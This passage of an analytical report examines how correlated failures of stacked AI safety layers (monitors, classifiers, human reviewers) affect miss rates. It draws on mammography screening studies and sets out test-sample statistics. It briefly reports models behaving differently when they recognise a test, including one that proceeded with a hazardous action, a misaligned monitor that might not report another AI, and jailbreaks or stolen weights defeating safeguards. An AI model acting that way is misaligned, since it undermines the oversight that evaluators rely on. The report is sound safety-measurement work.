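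$$\text{harmful stopped}=900\,[\delta+0.9(1-\delta)]\qquad \text{harmless blocked}=10{,}000\,[\delta+0.1(1-\delta)]$$

With $\delta=0.5$, the monitor and reviewer together stop 855 harmful requests and block 5,500 harmless ones. Whatever the value of $\delta$, deference adds 100 false alarms for each extra harmful request it stops. Developers who hire people to clear false alarms therefore need them to disagree with the monitor sometimes, and some of that disagreement will release harmful requests.

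Deference has the opposite effects on someone checking a sample, making them less likely to notice the monitor's misses but also less likely to judge harmless requests harmful. A reviewer as error-prone as the one in the table shouldn't block requests straight from a random sample, since five extra catches would come with 4,950 extra false alarms. The sample is more useful for finding out what the monitor misses. If it contains only requests that the monitor passed, the reviewer can work out the verdict, so the designer needs to mix in some flagged ones to keep the verdict hidden.

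Reviewers who handle appeals, like those who confirm flags, know the monitor's verdict and may defer to it. But this deference affects only the users who appeal, and most of the wrongly blocked users in this example never do. The appeal reveals the flag, so the reviewer can't be blind to it, but they could still record a judgement before reading the monitor's reasons.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates errors in US food-assistance payments. Its results suggest that looking beyond the machine's flags is worthwhile. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect in principle, 17 jurisdictions could reach their target by reviewing its flags alone, and 25 could when ordinary review was added. Even when the AI flagged all the detectable errors, adding ordinary review raised the number from 21 to 27.

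### A person with a decision aid

Real reviewers are usually more willing to condemn an item if the machine has flagged it, but they don't follow flags blindly. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, model this with the same signal-detection theory that applies to adding detectors' scores. In their model, a person condemns an item when the evidence against it exceeds a cutoff.

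Five quantities determine how well the reviewer and the machine aid perform together: the reviewer's signal-detection sensitivity $d'_H$, the aid's sensitivity $d'_A$, their cutoffs $c_H$ and $c_A$, and the correlation $r_{AH}$ between the information each receives.

The person needs two cutoffs, a lower one after an alert and a higher one after silence. Let $\beta$ be the number of times likelier the evidence must be under "harmful" than under "harmless" before the person should condemn the item. After an alert, the best value changes to

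$$\beta_{\text{alert}}=\beta\;\frac{P(\text{alert}\mid\text{harmless})}{P(\text{alert}\mid\text{harmful})}$$

When the aid gives no alert, the same rule applies, with the probabilities of no alert in place of those of an alert. The cutoff should therefore shift a lot if the aid is accurate and not at all if it is useless.

In Meyer and Kuchar's example, the person and the aid each have a sensitivity of 1, their information is independent, and a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm. The aid alerts on 79% of harmful items and 42% of harmless ones. If harmful and harmless items are equally common, the person's best cutoff without the aid is −0.69, where zero is midway between the average evidence for harmful items and for harmless ones. The best cutoff drops to −1.32 after an alert and rises to 0.31 when there is none. The second row of the next table gives the resulting error rates.

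In the third row, the aid does harm. The same person now trusts an aid as though its sensitivity were 2, when it is actually 0.5. The aid alerts on 60% of harmful items and 40% of harmless ones.

| | Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 11.6% | 57.7% | 1.00 |
| Equally good aid, trusted the right amount | 11.7% | 45.5% | 1.30 |
| Weak aid, trusted far too much | 27.5% | 43.1% | 0.77 |

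The good aid removes a fifth of the false alarms and leaves misses almost unchanged. The weak aid lowers false alarms to 43.1%, but the unaided person would have reached the same rate with fewer misses (20.5%) by using a stricter cutoff.

Even with the right amount of trust, the weak aid would have raised sensitivity only to 1.08. An aid much better than the person leaves little for the person to add. With sensitivities of 2 for the aid and 1 for the person, the best the pair can do is 2.06, and if the person overrules the aid too often, the pair does worse than the aid alone. Meyer and Kuchar approximate the best possible result as

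$$d'_{\text{pair}}\approx\sqrt{d'^2_H+d'^2_A-0.3\,d'_H d'_A}$$

These figures are optimistic, because people and their aids often look at much the same evidence, and a positive $r_{AH}$ reduces the benefit.

Agreement with the machine doesn't prove that the person defers to it too much, though. In the second row, the person misses 3% of harmful items when there is an alert and 43% when there is none. The person's errors are strongly linked to the machine's, even though the two have independent information and the person uses the machine's verdict perfectly.

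The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes *automation bias* as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. In the model, a reviewer with automation bias moves the cutoff further than the aid's accuracy justifies, and one with *algorithm aversion* moves it too little. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people tended to give good aids too little weight and useless ones too much.

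### Two people reading the same X-ray

Breast screening provides the best evidence on pairs like these, because readers combine their verdicts under known rules and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers they missed. In screening, a flag means calling a woman back for further tests.

Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, used 106,093 Dutch screens to compare several rules for referring women for further tests. One radiologist would have found 63.9% of the cancers. Two would have found 68.8% if either could refer a woman, and 68.6% if they had to settle disagreements by discussion. Discussion removed only 25 of 1,473 referrals, so the two rules gave nearly the same results.

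Radiographers, who take the X-rays, added more than the second radiologist did. One radiologist and a pair of radiographers would have found 75.2% of the cancers if any flag led to a referral, but referrals would have risen from about 1.4% to 2.0% of women. The radiologists didn't know the radiographers' verdicts, whereas the second radiologist could see the first one's. The gain could come from that independence, from different training or from a greater readiness to flag.

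In the same study, radiologists reviewed X-rays from 713 women whom only the radiographers had flagged, and they knew what the radiographers had seen. Of these women, 64 turned out to have cancer. The radiologists referred 36 of the 64 and cleared 563 of the other 649, so they removed 87% of the false alarms but also dismissed 44% of the cancers the radiographers had caught.

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied how seeing a colleague's verdict affected second readers in the screening of 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader had flagged a woman attending her first screening, the second reader also flagged her 74.7% of the time if they could see the verdict and 69.8% if they couldn't. We would expect this gap if second readers deferred on about one in six of the flags they would otherwise have rejected. When the first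 reader had not flagged her, seeing the verdict made no difference.

The rate of cancer detection was similar whether or not the second reader could see the first verdict, but a slightly larger share of the women called back had cancer when the second reader was blind to it (22.1% against 20.6%). Screening centres mostly stuck to one practice, so other differences between them could explain this. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study of a programme that didn't send disagreements to arbitration. Blind double reading found 83% of cancers there, compared with 76% when the second reader could see the first verdict.

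### What readers miss when software marks the image

Computer-aided detection, an older type of software, marks suspicious areas for a radiologist to look at again. It can make radiologists more likely to flag a case whether or not the woman has cancer. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports that when 19 radiologists used it on a test set, they identified cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2%, but also called back 23.9% of women without cancer, up from 16.9%.

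A British trial from 2008, summarised in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, found that one reader using detection software found almost as many cancers as two readers, 7.02 per 1,000 women against 7.06. The single reader with software also called back more women, 3.9% against 3.4%.

Results from everyday use in the United States were less encouraging. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* compared more than 600,000 readings by 271 radiologists. The radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the detection software and 87.3% without it, with almost identical false-alarm rates. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways, the odds of finding a cancer were about half as high with the software. At those odds, a radiologist who finds 87% of cancers unaided would find about 78% with the software,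 though the estimate is imprecise.

A likely reason is that readers search less carefully where the software has marked nothing. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes this as over-reliance, which increases both misses and false alarms when the software is wrong. Warnings may help, since *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that people who knew about the software's drawbacks beforehand relied on it less while keeping its benefits.

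### When people overrule the AI

AI can now read mammograms as a separate screening layer. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using past screens of 45,602 women from two English centres. They kept the first reader's original verdict and replaced the second reader with Google's AI. Pairs of human arbitrators, who saw the AI's marks, then decided the cases where the two readers disagreed. At one centre, the arbitrators also reviewed cases that both readers had flagged.

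| | Human second reader | AI second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged by either reader | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Cancers still flagged after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Healthy women flagged by either reader | 8.7% | 11.8% |
| Healthy women still flagged after arbitration | 3.5% | 3.2% |

The percentages of cancers are low because the study counted those that appeared up to 39 months later, some of which nobody could have seen on the original X-ray.

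The AI and the first reader together flagged many cancers that two people had missed, which is what an any-flag pair needs. Human arbitration then reintroduced human blind spots and lost most of that gain. Among cancers that women discovered between screening rounds, the share flagged fell from 32.4% to 8.8% after arbitration. The arbitrators correctly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, but they also overruled 93 of its true flags, 80 of which were cancers that the original screening had missed.

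In total, arbitration in the AI group removed about 3,900 false alarms and about 117 correct flags, or 33 false alarms for each cancer lost. Some of those flags were correct only by luck. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 overruled cases, and in 36 of those 84 the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who saw no cancer at the marked spot had good reason to reject the flag.

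A Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, also suggests that readers can trust AI too little. The AI was a third reader, and radiologists met to decide whether to call back each woman whom at least one reader had flagged. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they called back 14.2% of women flagged by only one radiologist, and 3.4% of those called back had cancer. They called back only 4.6% of women flagged by only the AI, but 22% of those called back had cancer. So a flag from the AI alone led to a cancer diagnosis about 1% of the time, twice as often as a flag from one radiologist alone, even though it was only a third as likely to lead to a callback.

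The strongest results come from a different arrangement, tested in the Swedish MASAI trial. The AI sent examinations that it scored as high-risk to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas for them. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the final results for almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, and both groups had a 1.5% false-alarm rate. The rate of cancers discovered between screenings was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading, a difference small enough to be chance.

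The trial can't separate the benefit of seeing the AI's marks from the benefit of having two people read the riskiest cases. Its gain also isn't typical. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies and found that screening with AI detected about as many cancers as ordinary double reading. In November 2026, England began a much larger trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

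### People reviewing AI output

Experiments outside medicine find both too much trust in AI and too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US military cadets and members of the public received advice from an AI system. In one group 9.0% followed incorrect advice, and in the other 3.9% did. Both groups were significantly more likely to reject correct advice. The experiment couldn't test whether people overlook problems when the AI raises no alert, the error that matters most for someone checking unflagged items.

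Effort also affects how often people correct a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. If a confirmer can uphold a flag with one click but must write a reason to clear it, that extra effort alone could lead them to defer to the machine.

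Showing reviewers evidence may work better than showing them only a verdict. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that gave people citations while they checked whether debt-collection cases met the legal requirements. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and review time fell by more than a quarter. False alarms became a smaller share of what reviewers flagged, with no sign that reviewers missed more. The confirmer with a fixed $\delta$ could never achieve this, but citations make it possible because they help reviewers judge the case, which raises the reviewers' own sensitivity.

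*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell whether an AI judge's findings help reviewers or reviewers just defer to them. Its reviewers checked AI-generated video advertisements for defects. With the AI judges' findings hidden, one reviewer marked far fewer scenes than a colleague did. With the findings visible, the same reviewer marked 59% of scenes, close to the 64% that others marked. The findings may have revealed real defects, or everyone may have been accepting the same suggestions. The product judge had flagged 91% of the scenes that reviewers marked as showing the product wrongly, but this is less impressive because it flagged 70% of all scenes. To separate the two explanations, people who never saw the findings would have to establish which scenes were defective.

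### How far the screening results carry over

Harmful requests may be much rarer than cancers, and people judge cases differently when what they are looking for is rare. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* had new radiologists read 758 real screening examinations, half of them from women with cancer. During ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, the original radiologists had flagged 64% of these cancers and 4% of the healthy women. The new radiologists flagged 84% of the cancers and 33% of the healthy women. With AI support, they flagged 78% and 15%, closer to the AI's own 69% and 4%.

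About 7% of the cases that Warren and colleagues' arbitrators reviewed were cancers. People who review an AI monitor's flags may see an even smaller share of real cases. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of harmful requests and 0.05% of harmless ones, fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. Reviewers who clear 98 flags out of 100 may come to expect the next one to be false. Planting known harmful requests in the queue might keep their cutoff for calling a request harmful from drifting.

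Heavy workloads would make this worse, and AI doesn't always reduce the most important work. In Warren and colleagues' study, the AI halved the number of ordinary human readings but increased arbitrations by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. A safety team that adds a sensitive monitor could similarly overload its most expert reviewers.

The difference in expertise is probably the biggest obstacle to applying the medical results. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that on British mammograms, Google's AI found 54.1% of cancers with a false-alarm rate of 5.7%, while the first human reader found 43.7% with a rate of 4.8%. In Meyer and Kuchar's model, those rates correspond to sensitivities of about 1.7 and 1.5. Combining two detectors that similar can help a lot if their information is different enough. But a contract reviewer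 may be much worse at judging whether a piece of exploit code is dangerous than the monitor that flagged it.

Less expert people also seem to defer more. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that second readers in Scotland agreed more often with first readers more experienced than themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which radiologists rated mammograms correctly about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 20% to 45% of the time when it was wrong, with the least experienced doing worst.

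It is often sensible for a reviewer to defer to a monitor with better judgment, but a reviewer who does so adds little as a second layer. The reviewer may still add something if they have information that the monitor lacks, such as a customer's explanation or the account's history. But asking customers for explanations would give attackers a chance to lie to the reviewer, which isn't a problem when radiologists look for tumours.

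## How much testing does it take to show that layers have the right correlation?

A developer who has tested two layers separately, but never together, should assume the worst overlap that their miss rates allow. By the bounds derived earlier, the combined miss rate is then the lower of the two miss rates for an any-flag pair and their sum for an escalation chain. If each layer misses 5% of harmful items, the developer should assume that the pair misses 5% and the chain misses 10%.

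If the misses are positively correlated, as they were for every pair of AI judges that Yang tested, the independence formula overestimates a chain's failure rate, but its estimate of 9.75% is hardly better than 10%. For an any-flag pair, the formula gives 0.25%, a twentyfold improvement that the developer should not claim without evidence.

### Opposite burdens of proof

A developer who claims that an any-flag pair misses very little needs an upper bound on the rate of joint misses, to show that they are rare. Claiming that overlap helps a chain takes a lower bound instead, to show that joint misses are common enough. For false alarms, the any-flag pair needs the lower bound and the chain needs the upper bound.

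| Claim | What the tests must show |
|---|---|
| An any-flag pair misses few harmful items | Joint misses are rare |
| Overlap makes a chain miss fewer harmful items | Joint misses are common enough, or the whole chain's miss rate is low |
| A chain raises few false alarms | Joint false alarms are rare |
| Overlap makes an any-flag pair raise fewer false alarms | Joint false alarms are common enough, or the whole pair's false-alarm rate is low |

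Failing to find a correlation doesn't meet either burden. Yang went further and tried to show that the rules and the judges err independently. The main criterion, fixed before the calculation, was that the odds of one layer missing an action should change by less than a factor of two when the other layer misses it. No pair passed. Three of the four pairs could not have passed with only 560 harmful actions, even if their misses had looked perfectly independent. All four pairs passed a looser criterion, a correlation between −0.3 and 0.3, but Yang rejected it because two judges whose misses were clearly linked also passed.

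### Ruling out joint misses

If two layers jointly miss a share $q$ of harmful items, the chance that $n$ independently chosen items produce no joint miss is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}\approx\frac{3}{q}$$

After $n$ tests without a joint miss, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the joint miss rate is below about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety tests of AI models. The next table shows what the rule gives for joint misses and what happens if one turns up.

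| Joint miss rate to rule out | Harmful items, if no joint miss occurs | Harmful items, if one occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 470 |
| 0.25% | 1,197 | about 1,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

Two independent layers with 5% miss rates would have only a 5% chance of passing the 0.25% test, which requires no joint misses in 1,197 items. Their true joint miss rate is exactly 0.25%, so they would produce about three joint misses on average. Even a stack with a true rate of 0.025%, ten times better than the target, would have only a 74% chance of passing. Developers therefore need either a stack much better than they intend to claim or many more items.

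Multiplying the layers' miss rates takes far fewer tests than measuring their combined miss rate directly, but it assumes that the layers fail independently. About 3,000 tests of each layer with no misses would support a miss rate of 0.1% for each, and multiplying those rates gives one in a million. Showing one in a million directly would take about three million tests. Only the assumption of independence makes up the difference. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify this assumption at very low failure rates, and that subjective arguments for it are too weak to let engineers take it for granted.

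Public test sets are small by these standards. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful prompts, has 520 prompts, so a run with no failures rules out only failure rates above 0.57%. The largest of the eight collections that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, enough to rule out rates above 0.14%.

It would be easy to have a language model write thousands more prompts, but variations on one template tend to succeed or fail together. If prompts come in families of $m$, and outcomes within a family have a correlation of $c$, the approximate number of independent prompts is

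$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)c}$$

When prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 1,200 prompts provide about as much information as 350 independent ones. A test with no failures then rules out failure rates above about 0.85%, rather than 0.25%. The same problem affects human attackers. Kaur points out that an expert who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the result of the last, has run one trial, not a hundred.

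Small tests also leave the correlation itself very uncertain. Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmful requests and ran their attack three times, and the typical 95% interval for the correlation between two layers was 0.343 wide. If two layers each miss 5% of harmful requests, a difference of 0.343 in correlation changes the rate at which both miss by 1.6 percentage points. That is more than six times the 0.25% rate expected if the layers were independent.

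### Showing that overlap helps a chain

To lower the safe figure for a chain, the tester needs to see at least one joint miss, since a test without any is consistent with no overlap at all. If the true joint miss rate is $q$, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ items is $1-(1-q)^n$. Li uses this to find how many tests it takes to certify any overlap, when the accepted chance of failing to do so is $\beta$:

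$$n\ge\frac{\ln\beta}{\ln(1-q)}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{q}$$

With $\beta$ at 5%, this is about $3/q$, the same as for an any-flag pair, although the chain tester hopes to see a joint miss and the any-flag tester hopes to see none. Li also proved that any method needs at least about $2.3/q$ tests to wrongly certify overlap at most 5% of the time and miss real overlap at most 5% of the time, so a cleverer method couldn't do much better.

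In the earlier example of two stages with 5% miss rates and Li's average correlation, $q$ is about 1.67%, so about 180 harmful items are enough to certify some overlap. But one joint miss in 180 items certifies an overlap of only about 0.03%, which would lower the safe figure for the chain from 10% to 9.97%.

Certifying a worthwhile improvement takes far more test items. The chain's true miss rate is 8.3%, and a tester needs about 3,200 items to have a 95% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 10%. Li shows that the number of items needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the threshold, so halving that gap would roughly quadruple the number.

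It is also better to test the whole chain than to calculate its miss rate from estimates for its parts. Suppose that, of 1,200 harmful items, each stage misses 60 and both miss 20, so the chain misses 100. Counting the chain's misses directly gives an upper bound of about 9.8% on its miss rate. Adding upper bounds for the two stages and subtracting a lower bound for their overlap gives about 12% at the same overall confidence, because the calculation has to allow for error in three estimates instead of one.

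Li's audits of the intrusion-detection system had the same problem. Li set a target failure rate of 5% for each of the two stages, which adds up to 10%, and then tried to certify a lower overall rate for 12 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | Average upper bound on the chain's failure rate |
|---|---|
| Add the two stages' target rates | 10% |
| Test the whole chain on 397 or 109 items | 12.4% |
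| Test the whole chain on 3,500 or 1,376 items | 8.6% |
| Combine separate bounds from the larger audits | just over 9.9% |

Each of the two datasets had its own audit size. The small audits gave worse bounds than simple addition, even though the chain's actual failure rate averaged about 7%. The larger audits did better on average, but their bound was below 10% for only 7 of the 12 combinations. Combining separate bounds improved on addition by only 0.6%, so a developer who buys stages from different vendors and never tests them together may gain almost nothing from their overlap.

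### A test protocol

The following protocol would provide the evidence for either arrangement:

1. Write down the claim, the target rate and what counts as a flag before running anything. Whether Yang counted referrals to a human as catches reversed five of the study's conclusions.
2. Collect harmful items of every type that matters, along with harmless traffic. Leave out items that anyone used to build or tune the layers.
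3. Run every layer on every item, even if an earlier layer has already stopped it.
4. Record the full table of outcomes, separately for harmful and harmless items and for each type of harm. Two layers have four possible outcomes per item, and three layers have eight.
5. Have people check the labels, starting with the apparent joint misses.
6. Run the assembled pipeline too, in case some layers change what others receive.
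7. Record the exact version of every model on every call, and repeat the tests after any change to a model, threshold or policy.

Running everything in step 3 can be expensive if one layer is a person. To count only joint misses, the person needs to read just the harmful items the other layer missed, which is about 60 of 1,200 if that layer misses 5%. But then the developer can't tell how many of the other 1,140 the person would have rejected, which is what matters if the two layers form a chain.

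Labels need checking because joint misses can be rarer than labelling mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave their automated grader the same prompts repeatedly, and its verdicts on whether an attack had succeeded differed in 4.7% of pairs of calls. That much noise could hide a joint miss rate of 0.25%.

The layers' verdicts can also vary between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single run of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, agreed with the majority of 20 runs on 92.5% of prompts, and it recommends at least three runs per prompt. To estimate how often both layers miss an item, the tester should average over those runs instead of using each layer's majority verdict. If two layers each independently miss an item on 40% of runs, both miss it on 16% of runs, but the majority verdicts would show both layers catching it. Extra runs of the same item don't count as extra items in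 the sample-size formulas.

Harmless traffic is easier to collect. To show that two layers share fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 harmless items, a developer needs about 30,000 items, which a busy service may receive in minutes. People need to check only the few items that both layers flag. Harmful items that both layers miss are much harder to find in live traffic because neither layer flags them.

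Version records matter because a provider can change a model without warning. Yang requested one version of Claude Opus and received an older one in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was the version recorded with each call. The older version judged 79% of the harmful actions in one collection but 32% in another, so a difference between the collections could have come from the difference in model version.

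When one layer changes, the tester may not have to repeat the whole test. If the layers don't alter each other's inputs, the tester can run just the new layer on the stored items and compare its verdicts with the other layers' old ones. A policy change takes more work because it can change any item's label by changing what counts as harmful.

### A bound that needs no joint tests

A developer who can't test two layers together can still improve on the safe assumption by testing each layer separately on each type of harm. Littlewood and Strigini average the limit described earlier, the better layer's miss rate on each type, over all the types. If type $i$ makes up a share $P_i$ of harmful items, and layers A and B miss shares $Q_{A,i}$ and $Q_{B,i}$ of it, then

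$$q\le\sum_i P_i\,\min(Q_{A,i},Q_{B,i})$$

The next table gives a made-up example.

| Type of harm | Share of harmful items | A misses | B misses | Both miss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | 2% | 15% | 2% |
| Biology | 30% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Fraud | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All | 100% | 8.2% | 10.3% | 2.5% |

Based on the overall miss rates alone, the upper bound on the joint miss rate of an any-flag pair is 8.2%. Using the miss rates for each type lowers that bound to 2.5%, without any assumption about correlation. If the misses were independent within each type, the joint miss rate would be only 0.34%. According to Littlewood and Strigini, that estimate is justified only if, within each type, at least one of the layers is about equally likely to miss every item. This is hard to show for a language model, which may be much more likely to miss some fraud requests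 than others.

The same figures are a reason not to use these layers as a chain. Within each type, a chain misses at least as much as its worse stage, so this one must miss at least 16% of harmful items. Calculated from the overall rates alone, the minimum would be 10.3%.

Splitting harms into finer types can tighten the bound, but it leaves fewer test items in each type. A layer that catches all 20 items of some type could still have a miss rate of almost 14%. Taking the smaller of two noisy estimates also tends to make the bound too low, so the tester should use each layer's upper confidence limit instead of its estimated miss rate. The 2.5% bound also depends on the mix of harms, and would rise to 10% if attackers switched entirely to fraud.

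### New inputs, and models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the test items resemble what the layers will face. Kaur shows that without this assumption, a clean test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. The layers might fail only on a kind of input that was almost absent from the test but makes up most real traffic. Yang's rules, for example, missed about 6% of harmful actions in each of two collections but far more on subjects they weren't written for.

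Li found an even more extreme case after moving first-stage classifiers from one dataset to another. Each classifier returned every label with a confidence score above a threshold, which had been set before the move so that the right label would be included about 95% of the time. In all 12 tests, the right label was never returned for any of 2,000 samples, although two models' top guesses were still right more than 75% of the time. Their confidence scores had dropped below the old threshold. At least 96% of the answers contained no labels at all, so an operator could have noticed the problem without knowing any correct labels. A sudden change in how often a safety layer flags traffic could provide a similar warning.

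A trained refusal is also harder to test because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that this could bias results either way. The model might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

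The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's awareness of a test changed its behaviour, and another in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested had little effect on a model's answers. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the tasks that looked most like tests may also have been the most obviously dangerous. In one episode, a model suspected a test and went ahead with a hazardous pour because it guessed that it was expected to.

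If a chatbot's refusals had a gap like that, the joint miss rate would rise in proportion. Suppose the refusal layer misses 24% of harmful requests in tests and 39% in use, and a monitor misses 5% of whatever gets past it in both cases. The joint miss rate would be 1.2% in tests and almost 2% in use, and adding more test items of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

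## Do published defence-in-depth arguments for AI model correlation?

Developers who argue for stacking safeguards usually explain why several layers should be better than one, and some warn that layers can fail for the same reason. But neither Google DeepMind, in its discussion of monitoring, nor OpenAI, in its statement of its principles, estimates how often layers fail together. Researchers, by contrast, have either tested a whole stack at once or added a correlation term when multiplying the layers' failure rates.

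Five questions help in judging such an argument:

1. How do the layers combine to stop harm?
2. Could several layers fail for the same reason?
3. What is the joint error rate, or the correlation?
4. Which stages follow the any-flag rule, and which the all-flag rule?
5. What happens to false alarms?

Four documents give enough detail to compare. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI that matches highly skilled people at most non-physical tasks. *How we think about safety and alignment* lists OpenAI's safety principles. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines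 whether different methods of making AI safe would fail under the same conditions.

| Document | How layers combine | Shared failures | Joint error rate or correlation | Any-flag and all-flag stages | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Using several detection techniques "creates defense in depth" | Techniques have "somewhat decorrelated failure modes" | Not found; research on combining techniques "has not quantified the benefit" | Not separated, though "uncertain cases" go to a larger model | Detection may flag "too many benign queries as harmful" |
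| OpenAI | "all of them would need to fail" | Not found; each safeguard has "unique strengths and gaps" | Not found; OpenAI tests components "individually as well as end-to-end" | Not separated | Not found |
| Clymer and colleagues | Each classifier can block a request alone; the first "immediately rejects harmful requests" | Safeguards might "suddenly fall to a universal jailbreaking method" | No miss rate; testers measure the time it takes to beat the stack | Not separated, though the role of each stage is clear | Not found |
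| Dung and Mai | Harm requires "that they all fail simultaneously" | The main subject | Two hypothetical extremes, $10^{-10}$ and 0.1 | Not separated; every technique is "redundant" | Not found |

"Not found" applies only to the document in that row. A developer may have calculated a joint miss rate and kept it private, or published it elsewhere.

### "Somewhat decorrelated"

Shah and colleagues describe four ways to detect misuse: probes, specially trained classifiers, language models with written instructions, and human review. They recommend combining these methods because the methods don't all fail in the same way. For instance, they suggest that people may be harder to exploit than language models, which are vulnerable to universal jailbreaks.

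This is a good reason to expect some difference between the layers' misses, but "somewhat" decorrelated could fairly describe a correlation of either 0.1 or 0.5. If two any-flag layers each miss 5% of harmful requests, 0.7% get past both when the correlation is 0.1, and 2.6% do when it is 0.5.

The same paragraph also recommends combining techniques to save time and money. A small model could monitor every prompt and pass the uncertain ones to a larger model. As in the Gemini cascade, the larger model never checks a harmful prompt that the small one confidently clears. Shah and colleagues recommend one arrangement that works better when the layers miss different things and another that works better when they miss the same things, without pointing out that these conditions conflict.

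They discuss false alarms as a drawback of detection. For example, they suggest that adding an instruction to nudge the model towards refusing may bother innocent users less than ending the conversation. They don't discuss how combining techniques changes the number of false alarms.

Elsewhere they advise keeping the people who attack the safeguards separate from the people who build them, "to reduce the risk of shared blind spots". They also warn that an AI monitor might itself be misaligned and choose not to report another AI's harmful actions. But they don't estimate how much these shared causes of failure would raise the joint miss rate.

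### Layers that guard different routes

OpenAI's principles give the any-flag rule in its simplest form, in which a safety incident happens only if every defence fails. The company's examples of defences include several kinds of safety training, monitoring after release, and information security.

These layers don't all guard against the same attack. Information security stops someone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It does nothing against a customer who tricks the model into answering a harmful request. A thief, meanwhile, can run the stolen model without OpenAI's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing. As Shah and colleagues explain, someone with the weights can get around many of the other safeguards. With one refusal layer and one monitor, the logic is closer to this:

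$$\text{harm} = (\text{refusal misses AND monitor misses}) \text{ OR weights are stolen}$$

Suppose a determined attacker tries both routes, and each of the three defences independently has a 5% chance of failing against them. Multiplying all three rates would give a 0.0125% chance of harm. The actual chance is about 5.2%, because an attacker who steals the weights doesn't need to get past the other two defences. Multiplying all three rates wrongly treats defences on different routes as backups for each other, and measuring their correlation wouldn't correct that mistake.

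The list also contains several layers that could fail from a common cause, because they all come from training the same model. OpenAI trains its models to hold to safety values, handle conflicting instructions, stay reliable under uncertainty and resist adversarial inputs. If an attacker disguises a harmful request so that the model doesn't recognise it, the training in safety values and the training against attacks may fail together.

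A short statement of principles doesn't need an engineering analysis, and OpenAI is right in its more modest claim that stacking layers reduces the odds of something getting past all of them. OpenAI's system cards are more specific. For example, the recall figures for GPT-5.6's monitor cover the whole monitor, so they already include any overlap between its stages.

### Risk grades in words

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk from misaligned models through a series of claims, whose headings give probabilities in words. One claim is that unknown, severe misalignment that pervasively affects a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Another is that, if such misalignment did threaten catastrophic harm, the harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

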